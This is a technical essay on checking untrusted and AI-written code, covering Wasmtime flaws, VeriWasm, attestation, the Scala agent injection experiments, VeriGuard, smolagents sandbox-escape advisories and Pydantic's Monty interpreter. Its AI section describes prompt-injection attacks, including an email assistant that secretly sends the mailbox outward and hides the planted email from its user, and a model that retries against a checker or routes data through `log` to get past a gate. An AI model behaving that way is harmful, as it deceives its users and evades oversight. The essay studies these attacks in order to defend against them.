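Formal verification can miss flaws when its model falls behind the code, as happened with Wasmtime. Researchers had verified the rules by which its compiler, Cranelift, chooses machine instructions, but nobody had updated their model to include changes made in version 32. One of those changes introduced the critical flaw that the maintainers disclosed in April. When the team updated the model, the verification detected the flaw at once. The Bytecode Alliance now plans to run the verification on every change to the rules. The eBPF developers already do this for part of their verifier with Agni, a tool that proves that the code tracking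 ranges of possible values is sound.

Another option is to avoid the compiler. Conrad Watt's formal description of WebAssembly comes with a verified interpreter, which executes a module's instructions without first translating them to machine code. Interpreters usually run code much more slowly, but a retailer who totals short lists might accept that. The retailer would still have to trust the host functions and the compiler that built the interpreter.

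### Checking the machine code

A consumer who needs compiled code can check the compiler's output. In 2012, Greg Morrisett and colleagues published RockSalt, which does this for Native Client, Google's earlier system for running untrusted machine code in a browser. RockSalt rejects any program that might access memory or jump to code outside the sandbox. They proved in the proof assistant Coq that the programs it accepts stay inside the sandbox, assuming their model of the x86 processor is accurate.

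VeriWasm, which Evan Johnson and colleagues published in 2021, applies the idea to WebAssembly. It checks that memory accesses and jumps in the compiled x86-64 machine code stay within the sandbox. If it accepts the order-total module, the retailer doesn't have to trust the compiler to confine the module. A compiler error could still produce a wrong total, because VeriWasm checks only confinement.

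Checking a module's machine code could catch only some of the recent flaws. Six of the 11 flaws that the AI tools found in April were in Wasmtime's compilers. The other five were elsewhere in the runtime, such as in the code that converts text between formats, where this check wouldn't find them. VeriWasm also doesn't cover ARM64, so it wouldn't catch one of the two October flaws, which affects only that architecture.

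### Separate processes

Another approach is to limit what an escaped module can do. McCann suggests running the modules and host functions in one operating-system process with no means of input or output, and the directive interpreter in another. The first process would pass finished directives to the second. A module that escaped from Wasmtime would then still be in a process that can't open a file or contact the metrics server.

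A restriction enforced by the operating system works even against undiscovered flaws, because it doesn't depend on how the module escaped. The operating system must now also be trusted to enforce that restriction. An escaped module could still change other modules' results, read their data or forge directives in their names. The retailer can reduce this risk by giving each producer a separate process. The interpreter should also decide what to permit based on the process that sent the directive, and ignore any name written in it.

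McCann lists the separation as future work. For a retailer that runs strangers' modules, the separation deserves priority over further work on certificates, because every critical 2026 Wasmtime flaw in the table could defeat even a gate that works perfectly.

### Hardware attestation

Attestation instead addresses which software is running. The accounting firm could still run one module and return another's certificate if it only had to supply McCann's attestation record. In hardware attestation, the processor signs a hash of the software it loaded, using a key the firm can't extract. If that software includes the gate and signs the module's hash together with the input and the result, the retailer has evidence that the firm used the right module.

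McCann proposes the less ambitious step of including hashes of the runtime, the allowlist and the interpreter in the attestation record. Without hardware support, the firm's own system would compute those hashes, so a dishonest firm could report false ones.

Even genuine attestation only identifies software. It could show that the firm ran a Wasmtime version with a known flaw, but it can't reveal an unknown flaw. The hardware doesn't restrict side effects either. As McCann notes, Intel's SGX protects code from the computer's owner but lets that code request any input or output. The retailer also has to trust the chip and its manufacturer.

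### Choosing the right rule

Even with a perfect checker, a perfect runtime and trustworthy hardware, the retailer would have to decide what the checker should enforce. A rule that every import must be on the allowlist is easy to check, but the retailer adopted it for another reason, perhaps to stop competitors from learning how many orders it receives.

The retailer can test the rule by writing modules that do what it wants to prevent. For example, three modules could leak the order count, one through the log, one through an HTTP directive and one through its running time. A correct checker would accept all three if `log` and the directive functions are on the allowlist. Whether they reveal the count depends on who can read the log, which addresses the interpreter permits and who can time the calls. The retailer has to check these itself, and change the rule or the system around it if the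 exposure is unacceptable.

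## When an AI model writes the code or the certificate

A sound check gives the same answer whoever wrote the code. McCann's gate refuses an order-total module that imports `send`, whether the file came from a careful employee, a criminal or an AI model. On this argument, a retailer who already checks strangers' code can check code from an AI model the same way. Odersky and colleagues treat the cloud model that writes the code as a possible attacker.

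The argument also covers some certificates. A model can safely write a proof because the consumer checks it. It is riskier to let the model write the rule the proof is about, or sign a statement that the code is pure, because the consumer then relies on the model's judgement unless a person reads the rule or the code.

Real checkers have bugs, and the people who write their rules overlook things. These flaws matter more with a model than with most human authors, because a model writes far more code, can be manipulated by text it reads into acting against its user, can try again seconds after a rejection, and may be good at finding flaws in the checker.

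### Volume

Suppose a faulty checker wrongly accepts one submission in 10,000. A retailer who buys ten functions a month would accept a bad one about every 83 years. If a model submits 10,000 functions a day, the retailer would accept a bad one every day on average.

Asking people to approve each submission doesn't solve this. Meijer warns in *Guardians of the Agents* that users who face constant security prompts start clicking "Allow" without reading them. It's better for people to review the parts that stay the same across submissions, such as the allowlist and the host functions. The reusable part of the Scala system is about 1,000 lines, and each new field of use adds a few hundred lines of method signatures and data types. A person can review that code once, no matter how many functions the model writes afterwards.

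### Manipulation through text

A model that has written clean code for months can still be attacked through prompt injection, in which a document it reads contains an attacker's instructions. In Meijer's example, an assistant has separate tools for fetching and sending emails, and the user asks it to summarize the inbox. One email claims that, for legal compliance, the assistant must send a summary of the mailbox to an outside address without telling the user. The assistant does so, then shows the user an ordinary-looking summary that leaves out the malicious email.

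Attackers can also plant instructions in a tool's description or results. A signature showing that a trusted model wrote a module is therefore weak evidence, because the consumer doesn't know what the model had read.

Checking the code itself still works, because planted text can change the module but not the gate's rules. Odersky and colleagues say their system doesn't stop such text from influencing the model, but any code the model submits must still pass the compiler. Without breaking the rules, a manipulated model could still return a false total or request a permitted effect with a harmful address.

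### Retries guided by error messages

When a checker rejects a program, it usually returns an error message, which a model can use to write a better version at once. If the checker is sound, the number of attempts doesn't matter. If it has a flaw, repeated attempts can find it. Suppose each attempt has an independent 1-in-1,000 chance of getting past the checker. The chance of at least one success is 63% after 1,000 attempts and 95% after 3,000. Informative error messages could raise the odds further.

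A model can leak data without being hostile. Suppose its instructions tell it to keep the operations team informed of the order count, and the gate rejects `send`. The model may try `log` next, or put the count in the address of an HTTP directive, and so leak it while responding sensibly to every message.

Hiding the checker's error messages would mainly hurt honest producers, because an attacker can often run a copy privately. It makes more sense to limit the number of attempts, keep the rejected versions, and have a person investigate when a model repeatedly submits code that would have the same forbidden effect.

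### Skill at finding flaws

The best evidence on this difference concerns Claude Mythos Preview, a model that Anthropic gave to selected organisations in April 2026. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), a review published in June, combines about fifteen cybersecurity benchmarks into one index. Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025 on that index, with a 90% confidence interval of 3 to 13 months.

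Most of those benchmarks measure exploit development, which means turning a known flaw into a working attack. One of them uses 41 flaws in V8, a JavaScript engine that, like Wasmtime, has to confine untrusted code. A retailer should therefore expect attackers to start exploiting a Wasmtime flaw sooner after it is announced.

The evidence on finding new flaws is less clear. Across 21 organisations, recorded serious flaws in May 2026 were 262% above the 2025 baseline. But Anthropic's programme offered up to $100 million in credits for its models, so the organisations may have found more because they searched more. In curl, a heavily audited program for transferring data, Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms. Epoch AI concludes that earlier models were already good at finding flaws, and that the newer model's advantage lies more in judging which findings are real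 and serious.

*Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), also describes the model as a marked improvement over its predecessors, especially in simulated attacks with many steps. According to The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack*, AISI estimated in November 2025 that AI cyber capabilities were doubling every eight months. It shortened the estimate to 4.7 months in February 2026, and Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then exceeded that pace.

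In these tests, people told the models to attack, so the results show what a manipulated model might manage, not that a model asked for an order total would look for a flaw in Wasmtime on its own. Defenders benefit from AI too, provided they search first and install the fixes quickly, as shown by the AI-assisted search that found 11 Wasmtime flaws before April's advisories.

### The Scala agent experiments

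Odersky and colleagues tested how well type-based protection withstands manipulation. They gave a small Scala project to an AI agent, a model that repeatedly runs code and reads the results. The project included a folder of secrets containing API keys, a database and confidential documents. An untrusted cloud model wrote the code, and a trusted local model could process the secret text.

Each trial ran in two modes. The code received secrets as ordinary strings in one mode and inside `Classified` containers in the other. Only pure functions can process the contents of a `Classified` container.

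The researchers ran 131 trials for each model in each mode. In 120 of them, they paired each of 12 legitimate tasks with each of ten injection attacks. The tasks included listing the functions of a web application and summarising a confidential incident report. Some attacks were notes in code comments. Others imitated system instructions, claimed that the secrets were only test data, or supplied finished Scala code for reading them. In the remaining 11 trials, the user was the attacker. Five users asked for secrets outright, and six pretended to have authority, for example by posing as an administrator replacing passwords in an emergency.

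The researchers counted a trial as safe if no secret appeared in the agent's output.

| Model | Kind of trial | Safe with typed protection | Safe without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Injection | 120 of 120 | 120 of 120 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Malicious user | 11 of 11 | 9 of 11 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | All | 131 of 131 | 129 of 131 (98.5%) |
| MiniMax M2.5 | Injection | 120 of 120 | 117 of 120 |
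| MiniMax M2.5 | Malicious user | 11 of 11 | 3 of 11 |
| MiniMax M2.5 | All | 131 of 131 | 120 of 131 (91.6%) |

Ten of the 13 leaks came from the 11 malicious tasks, so the overall percentages depend heavily on the mix of trials. If malicious and non-malicious trials had counted equally, MiniMax's score without protection would have been about 62% instead of 91.6%, and Sonnet's about 91%.

The perfect scores are consistent with what the type system is supposed to guarantee, but they are a limited test of it. The measure covers only the agent's output, so it could miss a secret that the agent sent somewhere else. The attacks targeted the model's judgement, and none of those described exploits a flaw in the compiler or a weakness in a trusted class, such as the cache that passes a secret to a hostile key.

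Protection didn't make the agents less useful. On the 120 trials with legitimate tasks, Sonnet responded correctly in 99.2% with protection and 83.3% without. For MiniMax, the rates were 90.0% and 88.3%. Odersky and colleagues suspect that Sonnet's large gap is partly an artefact, because without protection it often ran out of time or stopped to warn the user about an attack.

They also tested whether writing Scala makes agents worse at ordinary work. τ²-bench simulates customer service for an airline and a shop, and SWE-bench Lite consists of 300 real software problems. In the table, the first figure in each pair is for an agent that calls its tools one at a time in the usual way, and the second is for one that writes capability-checked Scala.

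| Model | Airline | Retail | SWE-bench Lite |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b | 43.8% / 45.2% | 53.3% / 57.0% | – |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 58.4% / 61.0% | 75.1% / 77.5% | 43.3% / 41.7% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 57.8% / 58.6% | 74.6% / 75.5% | – |

The Scala agents did slightly better at customer service, and MiniMax solved five fewer software problems. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of capability checking, because the Scala agents could also combine several tool calls in one program. Checking might still reduce performance slightly, with this advantage masking the loss. A test against agents writing ordinary, unchecked code would show whether it does.

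On τ²-bench, only 0.32% to 7.93% of programs were rejected and needed another attempt, depending on the model and the task. Those programs took 1.06 to 1.39 retries on average. Common mistakes included mishandling missing values and writing dollar signs incorrectly in Scala, neither of which involves side effects.

AgentDojo, a standard test of prompt injection, covers banking, office work, Slack and travel. Odersky and colleagues ran 963 injection trials with each of two models. Every attack failed with Gemini 2.5 Pro, and one succeeded with o4-mini-high. In that trial, the attacker had planted praise for a different hotel in one hotel's reviews. The agent booked the right hotel but quoted the reviews to the user, which counts as a successful attack in AgentDojo.

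The Scala system matched the security of CaMeL, an earlier defence that tracks data while a program runs. With o4-mini-high, the Scala system completed 53% of the office tasks against CaMeL's 81%, and 48% of the Slack tasks against 69%, though Odersky and colleagues call the two systems' usefulness comparable. With Gemini, the two were within nine percentage points of each other in banking, office work and Slack.

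These results may provide little evidence about purity. The agent's instructions include a warning that side effects inside a function passed to `map` happen immediately, which suggests the compiler did not enforce purity there. The protection probably came mostly from hiding emails, files and reviews from the agent, so that it never read the planted instructions.

### Checking a plan before it runs

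Meijer proposes that an agent write a complete plan, which a verifier checks before anything runs. A plan to summarise an inbox, for example, fetches the emails as `emails_fetched`, passes them to a summarising tool, and returns the summary. The agent writes the plan before it has seen any of the emails, so a planted email can't make it add a step that sends mail.

A malicious tool description or user could still corrupt the plan, so the verifier enforces a rule that nothing from the fetched emails may reach the body of a message to an outside address. Existing analysis tools such as CodeQL can trace that path through the plan. Meijer presents no measurements. The approach also can't carry out a request such as "do whatever my accountant's email asks", because the plan is fixed in advance.

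The proposal also depends on the rule, as Meijer shows with an agent that has to delete `foo.txt` and `bar.txt`. Its tool `delete_file` accepts patterns, so `*.txt` stands for every text file. The verifier starts with these two rules:

```
delete_file(pattern)
    afterwards: no file that matches pattern exists

the plan
    afterwards: foo.txt and bar.txt do not exist
```

Suppose the folder also contains `orders.txt`, and the model submits a plan with the single step `delete_file("*.txt")`. Both named files match the pattern, so neither exists afterwards, and the proof that the plan satisfies its rule is valid. But the step also deletes the retailer's `orders.txt`.

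The missing part is a frame condition, which says what must stay the same. John McCarthy and Patrick Hayes described the underlying difficulty, the frame problem, in 1969. Meijer adds a condition to `delete_file` that files not matching the pattern stay as they were, and writes that the `*.txt` plan then fails. But that condition alone doesn't make it fail, because `orders.txt` does match the pattern and the plan's own rule still doesn't mention it. The plan needs a frame condition too:

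```
delete_file(pattern)
    afterwards: no file that matches pattern exists
    afterwards: every other file exists if and only if it did before

the plan
    afterwards: foo.txt and bar.txt do not exist
    afterwards: every other file exists if and only if it did before
```

Now the verifier rejects `*.txt`, because it would delete `orders.txt`. It accepts a plan that deletes the two files one at a time. Without the tool's frame condition, it would reject that plan too, because it couldn't rule out that deleting `foo.txt` also removes `orders.txt`.

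Even the improved rule has a gap, because it covers only whether files exist. A plan that also emptied `orders.txt` would pass if the agent had a tool for writing files. Someone who sees only the word "verified" can't tell which of these rules the verifier proved. A purity rule is less likely to have this kind of gap because it is a broad frame condition, requiring everything outside the function to stay the same.

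### VeriGuard

In Meijer's example, a person can at least read the rule. Miculicich, Parmar and colleagues (2025), in *VeriGuard*, have a language model write it. The user describes a safety policy in plain English, and the model turns it into a Python function that allows or blocks an agent's actions, along with formal conditions that the function must meet. The system then works in four stages:

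1. A validator looks for ambiguities and asks the user about them. If no user is available, it picks the most plausible interpretation.
2. The model writes tests and revises the function until it passes them or reaches a limit on attempts.
3. Nagini, a program verifier for Python, tries to prove that the function meets the conditions. If the proof fails, the model uses the error to revise the function or the conditions.
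4. While the agent works, the function examines each action before it happens.

In the third stage, the model can succeed by weakening the rule. Miculicich and colleagues acknowledge that the proof is only as good as the conditions, which the user has to check by hand.

The fourth stage has another weak point, because a language model also supplies the function's input. Suppose the retailer's policy is that the agent may email only company addresses:

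```
def allow(recipients):
    return all(r.endswith("@shop.example") for r in recipients)
```

Nagini might prove that whenever this function returns true, every address in the list belongs to the company. But another model fills in the list from the agent's text. If it misses an outside address and returns an empty list, the function returns true and the message goes out, even though the proof is still valid. In an example from VeriGuard's own instructions, the text gives an email address for one recipient and only a name for another, and the resulting list includes a guessed address for the second.

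The VeriGuard paper tests its method on Agent Security Bench, which includes prompt injection, poisoned memories and hidden triggers. It compares the method with a simple guardrail, a language model that judges directly whether an action follows the policy. Both defences reduced successful attacks to 0% with all four models, so they differed only in how many tasks the agents still completed.

| Model | Attacks that succeeded without a defence | Tasks completed with the guardrail | Tasks completed with VeriGuard |
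|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 51.9% | 40.2% | 63.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 52.1% | 51.5% | 67.3% |
| GPT-4.1 | 63.7% | 44.6% | 57.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 49.9% | 68.3% | 85.1% |

When the researchers added VeriGuard's stages one at a time, successful attacks had already fallen to 0% before they added the verification stage, so formal proof can't explain the security result.

Letting agents replan after a violation may also account for much of VeriGuard's lead over the guardrail in task completion. With Gemini 2.5 Flash, agents completed 63.3% of tasks when VeriGuard stopped only the offending tool call and asked for a new plan. They completed 38.1% when it blocked the offending action, and none when it ended the whole task at the first violation.

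VeriGuard also made no errors on a test of access to hospital databases. On a test of rules for web agents, it was right in 95.1% to 97.2% of cases, slightly below a rival system's 98.4%. A retailer could reasonably use it as a filter, but only one function inside it is formally verified.

### Filtering Python by its syntax

Many agents write Python, which lets ordinary code open files and start other programs. One way to restrict it is to check each piece of a program's syntax as it runs and refuse the dangerous ones. Hugging Face's agent library, smolagents, includes an executor that does this. It allows only approved modules and functions, and it restricts attributes whose names begin and end with two underscores, because these expose Python's internals.

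Security advisories have repeatedly described ways around the code checker in Smolagents. INCIBE's *CVE-2025-5120* (2025) reports that attackers could use approved modules and functions to run arbitrary code on the host. OSV's *CVE-2025-9959* (2025) describes a second escape, caused by incomplete checks on double-underscore attributes. An attacker would use prompt injection to make the agent write harmful code, which the flawed checker would then let through. GitLab's *Advisories for Pypi/Smolagents package* lists a later flaw caused by an incomplete fix for the second.

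Python code is hard to filter because the language's objects are closely connected. An approved module may hold references to unapproved ones, and an ordinary value can lead to the interpreter's internals. The filter's developers have to find and close every such path, because an attacker needs only one. The designers of Joe-E faced the same problem with Java's standard library.

Running Python inside another environment doesn't isolate it if the code has unrestricted access to the host. GitLab's *CVE-2026-25905* (2026) describes a tool that ran Python through Pyodide, an interpreter that runs inside a JavaScript host. The tool didn't restrict Python's access to JavaScript, so any Python program could tamper with the surrounding JavaScript environment.

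### Interpreters that start with nothing

Monty, an open-source interpreter from the company Pydantic, implements a limited version of Python from scratch instead of removing dangerous features from the full language. It has no instruction for opening a file or a network connection. The consumer supplies a set of host functions, and Monty code can affect the outside world only through these functions and any folders or objects the consumer shares. For example, a retailer could supply `get_orders` but not `send`.

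This resembles a WebAssembly module with a short import list, but Monty looks up an unknown name only while the program runs. Like Ethereum's `STATICCALL`, it doesn't reject a program for a forbidden call that never happens. Before running a program, Monty can also check its types against a description of the supplied functions, which should reveal a missing function. In Pydantic's example, this check raised the total time from 4.5 microseconds to 4.8 milliseconds.

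When Monty code calls a host function, the interpreter pauses and sends the host a description of the call, much like a directive. It then resumes with the result. An order-total function can get today's exchange rate this way and use it in the same run, which McCann's pure functions can't do.

Monty code isn't functionally pure by default, even without host functions. According to the *Security model* page in Monty's documentation, programs can read the clock and get unpredictable random numbers unless the consumer changes the settings. An auditor who wants repeatable results has to fix the time and the random seed. The page also warns that host functions run with the full authority of the consumer's program. A function that fetches any web address it receives gives the model unrestricted network access.

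Pydantic has tested the Monty interpreter by paying people to break out of it. Pydantic reports that the first contest, in April 2026, drew about 1.5 million requests from around 650 internet addresses. One participant ran code on the host and read a secret within 48 hours. Pydantic's *Hack Monty Round 3 & Round 2 results* attributes the escape to a use-after-free flaw, in which a program uses memory it has already released. A bug in Monty's implementation could therefore expose the secret even if the interpreter provided no instruction for reading it.

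A second contest began at the end of May and nobody escaped, but that is only weak evidence that Monty has no more flaws. Pydantic has since moved the interpreter into a separate process that starts without the host's secrets. The process can serve up to 1,000 sessions before Monty replaces it, so a retailer whose producers don't trust each other should reduce that number to one.

Neither a filter nor Monty controls what a program does with data it is allowed to read. If the retailer supplies both `get_orders` and `send_email`, a manipulated model can pass the orders to `send_email`. Odersky and colleagues point out that sandboxes in general have this problem, because each step is permitted and only the combination causes the leak. To prevent it, the retailer needs a rule about where data may go, such as the one Meijer applies to emails, or a container that lets only pure functions work on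 the data inside it.
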